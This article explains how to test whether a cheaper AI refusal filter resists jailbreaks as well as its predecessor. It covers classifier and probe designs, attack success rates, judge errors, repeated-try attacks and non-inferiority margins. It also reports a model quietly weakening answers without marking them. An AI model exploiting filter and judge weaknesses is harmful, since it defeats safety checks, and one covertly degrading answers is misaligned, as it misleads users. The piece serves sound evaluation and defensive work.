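# Testing whether a new AI refusal filter blocks attacks as well as the old one

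## Refusal designs and the claim that a replacement is equally secure

Companies that sell access to AI models set them up to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A system's refusal design is all the means it uses to withhold that help, including what the user sees when it does. Many designs contain a filter, a component that inspects a request, a response or the model's internal state and can stop the answer. Some people try to get the help anyway, using inputs designed for that purpose, called jailbreaks. Developers replace their filters fairly often, usually to reduce computing costs or turn away fewer harmless requests, and each time they have to ask whether the new filter stops jailbreaks as well as the old one.

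A hypothetical team has a filter that works but costs too much, and it wants to switch to a cheaper one. The team first writes ten attacks. Five are obvious and state harmful requests in plain words. The other five are sophisticated and use disguises that the team knows from published research. Both filters block all ten, so the team reports that they are equally secure, and the company switches to the new one.

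The ten results are some evidence for the candidate, since a broken filter would probably have let one of the obvious requests through. But the claim in the report covers every attack that outsiders will try, and the team tried only ten, all of which it chose and wrote in advance. Ten blocks in ten tries are compatible with a filter that lets through about a quarter of such attacks. And because neither filter failed, the test could not show which was more secure.

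### The vocabulary, with a detective novel

Suppose a publisher runs an AI assistant for readers of a new detective novel. The assistant may discuss anything in the book except the identity of the murderer. The attack goal is the forbidden request, "Who did it?", before the attacker applies any technique to it. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the assistant name the murderer despite the restriction. A way of asking that extracts the ending of most novels in the publisher's catalogue is a universal jailbreak. In AI safety, the term covers a technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each study sets its own threshold for "most".

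An attack category is a group of attacks that rely on the same weakness. If the publisher's filter handles Welsh badly, all questions in Welsh belong to one category however much their wording differs, and testing a hundred of them gives little evidence of how the filter performs on anything else.

A person or model, called the judge, also has to decide whether a reply gave the murderer away. "It was the gardener" clearly does, but two judges could well disagree about "Look again at the gardener's boots in chapter four." *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, treats the judge as a function that takes a response R and a harmful goal G and returns true or false. The attacker looks for the input P that maximizes Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True]. This is a probability because a model can answer the same input differently from one try to the next, so a single blocked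 attempt does not settle whether an attack works.

The tester writes a fixed attack in advance and does not change it in response to the system under test. An attacker revises an adaptive attack after seeing how the system responds. All ten of the hypothetical team's attacks were fixed. A false refusal occurs when the system declines a harmless request, such as a reader asking for the name of the detective's sister.

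### How the main designs work

The oldest arrangement has no separate filter. Developers train the model that writes the answers to decline some requests itself, with a short apology. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this training as a binary choice in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent it infers from the request. They consider the result brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one wording of a question about igniting fireworks but flatly refused another wording that asked for the same information.

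Separate filters sit outside the model. An input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block an answer before it reaches the user. For the detective novel, the input filter would look for questions about the culprit and the output filter for the culprit's name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a pair of these filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, and trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and is not allowed. Depending on when a filter is triggered, the user may see a stock refusal instead of an answer, or an answer that breaks off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, tells them to discard the partial answer. On some OpenAI products, the user waits through an additional safety check and, if the answer fails it, sees the message "This content can't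 be shown", according to OpenAI's help pages.

With a filter in place, an attack must get past both the filter and the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the judge finds the response harmful. In the ten-attack test, the model may have refused the five obvious requests by itself. If so, neither filter needed to block them, and half of the evidence is about the model, which the team was not replacing.

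Two filters that each read half of an exchange can miss harm that shows only when the halves are read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company therefore replaced its pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the output in the context of the input. The new classifier caught more harmful content but needed 50% more computing. To reduce this, Anthropic added a probe, a very small classifier that looks for signs of harmful content in a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computing. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage, which combines a probe with the exchange classifier and makes the final decision.

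The user doesn't see the first stage. A false alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the probe can be set to flag exchanges readily. Anthropic also says that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output, and that the probe and the classifier each detect things the other misses. But an exchange that the probe passes never reaches the second stage, so the whole system can catch no more attacks than the probe flags. Testing with attacks that exercise only the strong second stage would therefore make the system look more secure than it is.

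Some misuse detection monitors conversations and is not part of a refusal design. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation just after responding. Like a probe, the method needs little extra compute because it reuses computation from the conversation itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessment stays hidden from users and does not block anything by itself. Such monitoring can replace a filter only if the developer is willing to release each response before it is assessed.

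In August 2025 OpenAI published safe completions, a training method it used for GPT-5. The method replaces the choice between full compliance and refusal with three responses. The model learns to give a direct answer when the request is harmless, high-level guidance without operational detail when the topic is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives when it cannot safely help even in part. In the later stage of training, each response receives a reward r = h · s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, a fully helpful answer that seriously violates policy scores 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the partial answer.

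With this design, the user gets more than a bare refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows GPT-5 responding to the fireworks question by declining to give specifications, pointing to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offering to draft a checklist for a supplier. The publisher's assistant would discuss the suspects and clues without naming the culprit. A judge that only counts apologies can't assess such responses, because it has to determine whether the remaining text, taken together, gives harmful help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to make refusals friendlier by adding explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests are refused.

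The last of the main designs hands a flagged request to a less capable model. In the novel example, that would be a model that has read everything except the final chapter. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, the system runs it again on an older or weaker model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice of the switch and an answer labelled with the model that wrote it, and can choose to have the conversation pause instead. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a switch. Some requests get no second model. The Opus models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning outright, according to Anthropic's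 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar design, in which automated monitors route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2.

Security in this design depends partly on the second model's lack of knowledge and partly on its own refusals, so a tester has to know which model answered. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records this. *Fallbacks*, a page of its manual, also warns that a refusal with no fallback normally goes on to scoring and typically gets a zero, the same score as a model that tried the task and failed.

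A hand-over can also happen without the user's knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's documentation disclosed at release that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers and developers objected loudly, and Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of such requests among those that fall back visibly. An outside tester would have had the same trouble as users in spotting the weakened answers, because nothing marks them as deliberately weakened.

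### Why developers replace a design, and what they claim when they do

The most obvious reason to replace a filter is to reduce the computing it needs. Anthropic's first pair of classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, while the probe-based successor adds about 1%. Another reason is to reduce false refusals. The first pair increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and in a month of real traffic the successor refused 0.05% of them. Even these small percentages affect many requests, especially from people who work in security or biology, because their questions most resemble attacks. Their complaints also give developers a reason to change a filter. When OpenAI introduced a scheme of wider access for vetted security professionals, it conceded that restrictions had made good-faith work harder. Occasionally a developer instead accepts more false refusals to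 close a newly reported gap, as Anthropic did with one of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters.

Cost and false refusals are easy to measure, but they don't measure security. A filter that never fires costs almost nothing and makes no false refusals, but it also blocks no attacks. A developer that announces savings therefore has to address attacks too, and generally does. Anthropic calls its cheaper system "even more robust" than the old one. OpenAI wants less friction "while still preventing malicious activity". In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter and cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic also verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on research content that is harmful or dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. A developer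 that switches filters without mentioning security still implies that the new one is equally secure, unless it means to admit that it has knowingly accepted more harm.

The strength of such a claim depends on the test behind it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Yuan and colleagues made a serious attempt to test their claim that safe completions improve safety on dual-use requests and keep it "comparable" on openly malicious ones. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two products that differ in many ways, and also trained a second pair of models that differed only in the method of safety training. The test set held about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered each prompt four times, and a grading model marked every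 answer safe or unsafe.

That is a far better basis than ten attacks, and the controlled pair makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the training method. But a sample of ChatGPT traffic mostly reflects what users send, so it is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker would write after studying the new design's responses for an afternoon.

### Three claims that sound alike

Let p_old be the share of all relevant attacks that get past the old filter, and p_new the share that get past the new one. A test can only estimate these numbers.

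A test can find no difference between the old and new filters because it used too few attacks or attacks that were too easy to block, so this result alone doesn't show that the new filter is equally secure.

The two filters are equivalent if p_new and p_old differ by less than some stated amount m, that is, if |p_new − p_old| < m.

The claim that "the new one is not worse by more than a margin" is also about the filters, but it limits the difference in only one direction: p_new − p_old < m. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. The margin m is the largest loss of security that would still count as "as good". The developer has to fix it before the test, because afterwards it is too tempting to choose a margin that the result meets.

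Suppose the old filter lets through 4 attacks in 100 and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new filter that lets through 5 is non-inferior, and one that lets through 7 is not. A new filter that lets through only 1 is non-inferior but not equivalent, since it differs from the old one by 3 points. No developer would reject a filter for blocking more attacks, so a replacement usually needs to be shown non-inferior rather than equivalent. Equivalence matters in rarer cases, such as when a researcher changes filters halfway through a study and needs the two halves to be comparable. For either claim, the evidence has to make a loss as large as the margin implausible, and a small observed difference is not enough to do that.

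Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from statistics. A loss of two percentage points may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a rude poem, but not if it is help with a pathogen. The same loss can also look small or large depending on how it is expressed. If successful attacks rise from 4 in 100 to 6 in 100, the increase is two percentage points, but it is also 50%.

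Published claims often omit the margin. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reports that the model scored lower than its predecessor on StrongReject, a test that applies jailbreak techniques to requests across several kinds of harm. OpenAI calls the result acceptable because it does not expect people to use the model for conversation. That reason is sensible, but it sets no limit on how much lower the score could acceptably go. For the next model in the series, OpenAI wrote that performance was generally "on par with or close to" that of GPT-5.2-Thinking, which leaves room for a possible loss of unstated size. The terms "comparable" and "generally trigger" also leave the margin unspecified.

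The hypothetical team said the new filter was "equally secure", which is literally a claim of equivalence. To justify the switch, it needed to show only non-inferiority, meaning that the new filter was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The team had never written down a margin, and it could report only that it found no difference in ten attacks.

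## What an attack success rate measures and when two rates can be compared

The hypothetical team based its claim on attack success rates of zero out of ten for both the old filter and the new one. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that obtained harmful help according to a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of such rates support no conclusion about which system is more secure. They borrow from measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify things that nobody can observe directly, such as the health of an economy.

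Chouldechova and colleagues begin with the example of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who says the new treatment is better is also using them to estimate survival among future patients, and is assuming that three-year survival is what "better" means. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not show which is better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found similarly mismatched comparisons in widely cited studies of jailbreaks.

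### The threat model

An attack success rate estimates the probability, written α, that an attack succeeds. To give α a definite meaning, the tester needs a threat model with three parts. The success criterion is the verdict experts would reach on whether each response gives harmful help, if they could examine every response. The goal distribution is the set of harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one. The conditions are what an attacker knows, what access they have and how many times they may try. A test can only approximate the first two parts, using a judge's verdicts in place of the experts' and a list of test requests in place of the goal distribution.

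For the detective novel, the criterion might be that the reply lets a reader identify the murderer. The goals might be the endings of all novels in the catalogue, weighted by sales, and the conditions might allow each reader ten questions. If any of these changes, so does α, even though the filter stays the same. The shares p_old and p_new, defined earlier over "all relevant attacks", therefore have no definite value until someone specifies which attacks are relevant.

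Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity well. A precise definition does not guarantee either. To use the paper's example, a tester could define harmful help as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

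When a developer replaces a filter, the old and new attack success rates can be compared if the criterion, the goals and the conditions are the same for both filters. Matching the conditions can be hard because testers often leave some of them unstated, such as whether the attacker rewrites each attack for the filter it faces. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of seven safeguards meant to work together, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) distinguish three quantities: which harmful goals an attacker can reach past each safeguard when free to tailor the attack to it, which identical inputs get past both of two safeguards, and what gets through the assembled system. None of these predicts the others. An earlier version of their work measured the first quantity but described it as the second.

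### One try or many

The number of tries makes the biggest difference in the cases that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old. But they generated and judged only one output per harmful request for the old method. For the new one, they generated 392 outputs per request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and judged only the output that a scoring model ranked most harmful.

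If each output has probability p of being harmful, and outputs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. So the new method could have scored much higher than the old one even if its individual outputs were no more likely to be harmful.

The Microsoft group repeated the experiment with 49 outputs for each request under each setting to see how much the settings themselves contributed. The single-try rate stayed at about 0.2 except under the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so the average hardly changed while repeated tries succeeded on many more requests.

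They then tested how well an attacker would do without any jailbreak technique. They sent 160 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, under a very random setting. They counted a request as successful if any of its 50 outputs was harmful, which gave a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier evaluation of the same model by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 0.88, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable by the group's own standard, although it expected the judges to mostly agree. Llama 2 is also an old model and was tested here with no separate filter, so the experiment is better evidence about scoring than about the security of current systems.

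A filter comparison can go wrong in the same way. Suppose filter A fails at random on 1% of tries, whatever the goal, while filter B always fails on 1% of goals and never on the rest. If a tester tries each goal once, both filters score 1%. After 100 tries per goal, filter A has failed at least once on about 63% of goals (1 − 0.99^100), and filter B has failed on only 1%. More tries can also reverse the ranking. If filter B always failed on 2% of goals, it would look twice as bad as A after one try, but by the third try A would have failed on almost 3% of goals and B on 2%.

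Real filters fall somewhere between A and B. A filter that reads only the input will usually give the same verdict on the same text every time, so repeating the text does not help the attacker, though rewording it might. Repeating the text can help against an output filter, because the filter checks a different answer on each try. Which filter is better depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one answer and can ask a hundred times would much rather face A. If the company closes accounts after two or three suspicious requests, the difference between A and B almost disappears.

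When a test uses several jailbreak techniques, the success rate depends on whether the attacker must use the same technique for every goal or may choose one for each goal. Suppose one technique works on half of the goals and another works on the other half. The best single technique has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who may choose a technique for each goal has a rate of 100%. Published papers have used the name "Top-1" for both calculations. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't convert one kind of rate into the other, because that requires a record of every attempt. A developer that might later want to compare a new filter with the current one should therefore keep the result of each attempt on each goal, not only the final percentage.

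### Requests that should not be in the test

The test requests can also misrepresent the goals. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories with more than 80%. These rates are less alarming than they look because some of the requests do not clearly violate a policy. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, the Microsoft group judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it, and answering two clearly would not.

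Such requests add bias as well as noise when the new filter is meant to reduce false refusals. The new filter should then answer the question about dating apps, but it will look less secure if the test counts that answer as a successful attack.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if both filters were tested on the same list of requests. If the developer trained the new filter on those requests, its rate does not measure how it handles requests it has not seen, though the old filter's rate still does.

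### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with the right requests and the same number of tries, a rate depends on the judge. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of truly harmful responses that it counts as harmful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. For single tries, the rate that a tester should expect to observe is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

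The first term is the successful attacks that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally secure systems, each with α = 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its mix of missed attacks and false alarms differs between them. The attack success rates expected from its labels are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The judge therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would see no reason for concern and would report a difference of 14 percentage points that does not exist.

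A tester who knows each system's error rates can solve the formula for α, which gives α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). The result is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The correction requires separate error rates for each system, but the Microsoft group found that jailbreak studies rarely report them.

Published results contain similar distortions. In one evaluation that the group cites, attacks succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested nine defences against 20 attacks and scored the outputs with three judges. For one defence, a specially tuned safety prompt, the choice of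 judge determined whether it appeared harmful, useless or helpful. It raised the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points under the main judge and lowered it by 0.8 points under a second, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Under the third judge, which only checks whether a response opens like a refusal, it lowered the rate by 2.0 points.

The success rate also depends on what the judge is shown. Hong and colleagues had the same judge assess saved outputs from one attack twice, once alongside the original harmful request and once alongside the attacker's disguised version. The success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. They conclude that two results can be compared directly only when the model, attack, defence, test requests, judge and all relevant settings match.

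### Designs that look different to the judge

Even when everything else is matched, two rates can be hard to compare if the designs respond in different forms, because the same judge can have different error rates on each. A stock refusal is easy to judge, but a safe completion is long, stays on the topic of the harmful request and may contain details that look operational to a judge without expertise. The judge may also misread an answer that breaks off partway or a confident but wrong answer from a weaker model.

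Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old filter always gives a stock refusal when it blocks an attack, and the judge never marks these refusals as harmful. The new filter gives partial answers instead, and the judge wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. If 1% of attacks truly succeed against each filter and the judge catches 80% of those successes, the measured attack success rate is 0.8% for the old filter and about 5.8% for the new one. The developer might then reject the new filter even though it is just as secure.

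The opposite error, in which the judge misses harmful responses, is more dangerous because it can hide a real increase in successful attacks. Suppose the judge makes no false alarms and catches 80% of the harmful responses from the old design, but only 40% of those from the new one because they include warnings and polite explanations. If attacks truly succeed 2% of the time against the old design and 4% against the new one, the measured rate is 1.6% for both, even though the new design lets through twice as many attacks.

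Judges respond to tone. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study of judges, cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Two kinds of judge also often mistook one older Claude model's unusual style of safe response for harmful help, though they rarely made this mistake with other models.

An attack can also fail because the filter hands the request to a weaker model that doesn't understand it. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but on average to only 24.8% of the same requests after an attack had rewritten them. In matched cases, small models that had answered the plain request could not understand the rewritten one. A test of the whole system should count such an attack as blocked, since the fallback model doesn't provide the harmful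 help. But this protection comes from the model's limits, and the developer would lose it by upgrading the fallback model.

### How well judges perform

A developer can estimate a judge's error rates by having people label a sample of the same responses. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, did this for a comparison of jailbreak resistance across leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that combines three automated scores. The first measures how fully the response complies, the second whether it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and the third how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores pass a threshold. The lists also include harmless information on the topic, which the judge ignores so that it does not count safe completions as compliance.

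Members of the organization's red team, who were not experts in weapons or the other subjects, labelled 600 responses. Their instructions dealt directly with the problem of form. A response that opens with an apology but then gives usable instructions counts as a success for the attacker. One that opens with "Sure" and never provides the harmful content does not. When two people labelled the same response they generally agreed. The automated judge matched the human labels on 89% of responses, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate, the share of true successes it missed, of 23.6%. The errors varied by subject and by model:

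| Responses | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | unknown |

Timm and colleagues say that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. The table supports this for Gemini and Grok, since the judge misses about the same share of successes on both. The judge's miss rate for the other two models is unknown, because the sample contained no responses from them that people finally labelled as successes. Any developer with a strong filter will have the same problem. The developer could address it by adding responses that experts know to be harmful, written in the style of the new design, and counting how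 many the judge catches.

The human labels are also flawed, because after the first round reviewers rechecked only the 84 responses on which the judge and the labellers disagreed. They did this without seeing either verdict and changed 18 labels. Rechecking disagreements is a sensible way to find mistakes, but without also rechecking the agreements, the second round could only improve the judge's apparent accuracy.

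Missed successes also make differences between filters look smaller. If a judge has the same error rates on both filters, the expected difference between their measured rates is (TPR − FPR) × (p_new − p_old). With FAR.AI's overall figures, TPR − FPR is 0.764 − 0.023, or about 0.74. Suppose the old filter truly lets through 4% of attacks, the new one lets through 6%, and the non-inferiority margin is 2 points. The new filter fails because its true rate is worse by the full margin. But the judge would on average report 5.3% and 6.7%, a difference of about 1.5 points, which is inside the margin. A developer that sets its margin in true successes has to correct the measured rates before applying it.

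Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a judge's consistency by sending it the same text twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, for 6,474 pairs. The verdict changed between harmful and harmless in 4.7% of them. Two filters that returned exactly the same responses could therefore have received different scores. To prevent this, the researchers had the judge assess each distinct response five times and used the majority verdict wherever that response occurred.

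The judge, itself a model trained to refuse harmful requests, sometimes declined to give a verdict. This happened on 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly where attacks had succeeded. Under the strongest attack there were 197 such cases, and a second judge from another company rated 152 of them harmful. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. It would have made no difference to the best safeguard, a separate classifier with a rate of 3%, because that one had blocked nearly everything before the judge saw it. Counting this way therefore makes weaker safeguards look better and understates the difference between them and the best one.

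One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without knowing the judge's verdict or which safeguard had produced them. The researcher agreed with 85% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts, but the judge had flagged only 69% of the responses that the researcher labelled harmful. The sample consisted mainly of responses on which the judge had given inconsistent verdicts or none, so the judge was probably more accurate over the whole test. Errors this large could not explain the gap between 3% for the best safeguard and 74% for the undefended model. They could easily hide a difference of a few points, which is what a developer replacing one good filter with another needs to detect.

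*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for automated judges. They did only slightly better than chance, on average, on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. But people labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and harmful responses that the first judge missed. The result applies only to the judges' accuracy on difficult cases.

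The study's more useful finding for comparing filters is that when an attack generates thousands of responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful, the judge has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, then with 50 tries per goal it would flag at least one response on about 69% of the goals (1 − 0.977^50), even if the filter blocked every attack. Errors on similar responses are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a tester who scores the best of many tries should have a person read the responses the judge counts as successes before reporting that either filter has failed.

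## How many attacks a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, ten attacks would be too few to show that the hypothetical team's filters are equally secure. Testers usually compare two success rates with a significance test. They assume that the filters are equal, calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and call the difference significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

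The team ran the same ten attacks on both filters. Only a discordant pair, an attack that one filter blocks and the other lets through, is evidence of a difference between them. If the filters are equally secure, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either filter. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. So even if the new filter had let through five of the ten attacks and the old one had blocked all ten, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level.

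A developer who hopes to find no significant difference can therefore get that result most reliably by running fewer attacks.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a new drug for a serious illness that already has an effective treatment. Giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so the researchers compare the new drug with the old one and try to show that the new one is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) advises drug companies on how to run such a trial.

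The method reverses the starting assumption. In the terms used for filters, the tester begins by assuming that the new filter is worse by the margin m or more, and then looks for evidence strong enough to reject that:

- starting assumption: p_new − p_old ≥ m
- claim that needs evidence: p_new − p_old < m

The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for p_new − p_old. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The new filter passes if the upper end of the interval is below m. The whole interval falls below the true difference in only about 2.5% of tests, so a filter that is worse by exactly m has about a 2.5% chance of passing.

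The results below are invented, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Attacks per filter | Old lets through | New lets through | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | −6.0 to +6.0 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 1,860 | 5% | 5% | −1.4 to +1.4 | Non-inferior |
| 1,860 | 5% | 6% | −0.5 to +2.5 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 8,000 | 5% | 6% | +0.3 to +1.7 | Non-inferior, but worse |
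| 1,860 | 5% | 3% | −3.3 to −0.7 | Non-inferior, and better |

A significance test would find no significant difference in any of the first three rows, but only the second gives good reason to switch filters. In the fourth row, the new filter is almost certainly less secure, but it passes because the loss is within the margin. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely supports calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar", and that a claim of equivalence usually needs a smaller margin.

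Medical researchers have separate reporting rules for noninferiority and equivalence trials. *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006) introduced them on the grounds that such trials pose particular difficulties in design, conduct, analysis and interpretation. Piaggio and colleagues revised the rules in 2012, and the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced the new version. A report on a filter should give at least the margin, the reason for choosing it, the number of attacks and the confidence interval.

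Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. In an ordinary drug trial, sloppy measurement tends to hide a real benefit, so the company has an incentive to be careful. In a non-inferiority trial, it can hide that the new drug is worse, and the drug passes. Similarly, both the old and new filters will block a broken attack, even if the new one is worse at blocking working attacks. Attacks on AI models are easy to get wrong. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that a small formatting error in the code of one automated attack could lower its success rate by 28%. The same attack's success rate on one model ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a competent researcher might reasonably choose.

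### Setting the margin

A developer can choose the margin, m, based on the harm that one successful attack could do. If the system receives N serious attempts a year, a loss of m adds about m × N successes. Suppose a thousand readers a year try to trick the publisher's assistant into naming the murderer. A margin of 2 percentage points allows 20 more successes a year, which the publisher might accept in return for a cheaper filter. Now suppose 50 people a year make serious attempts to get help with a pathogen. The same margin allows one more success a year. If the company would tolerate at most one more in ten years, the margin can be no larger than 0.1 / 50, or 0.2 percentage points.

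Nobody knows N precisely. The calculation also treats each success as a separate event, but once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, every reader can use it. A margin calculated this way is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

The old filter's benefit also limits how much worse the new one can be allowed to perform. In drug trials, the FDA defines M1 as the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo, and M2 as the largest loss of that effect that would be medically acceptable. M2 can never exceed M1, because a drug that loses the whole effect is no better than a placebo. For example, the FDA evaluated reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, by comparing it with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. M1 was set at the lower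 figure to be cautious. Reteplase had to preserve at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate larger than M2, and reteplase went on the market.

The margin, which is how much worse the new filter may be than the old one, should be smaller than the old filter's benefit. That benefit can be small because the model refuses many harmful requests by itself. Suppose 3% of attacks succeed with no filter and 1% succeed with the old filter, a benefit of 2 percentage points. With a margin of 2 points, a new filter that blocked almost nothing could pass if the test was large enough. Ensuring that the new filter keeps at least half of the benefit would require a margin of 1 point.

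According to the FDA, a wider margin can be justified if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other advantage, but the margin should generally be stricter if treatment failure is irreversible. By the same reasoning, a wider margin might be justified for a filter with far fewer false refusals, unless the harm it guards against is irreversible. The FDA also acknowledges that cost affects the choice of margin. Large heart trials seldom try to rule out a loss smaller than half the benefit, because doing so would require too many patients. AI developers have less reason to accept such a wide margin, since running an attack costs much less than treating a patient.

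The margin can also be relative. An absolute margin of 2 points is fairly strict if the old filter lets through 5% of attacks. But if the old filter lets through 0.1%, a new one that lets through 2% would be within the margin even though it lets through 20 times as many attacks. A relative margin, such as "at most 1.5 times the old rate", prevents this. The FDA gives a similar reason for using relative margins in heart trials. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, it lowers the death rate by 20 points in a group where 80% of patients would otherwise die, but by only 5 points in a group where 20% would. A 20-point margin based on the first group would be four times the drug's whole effect in the second.

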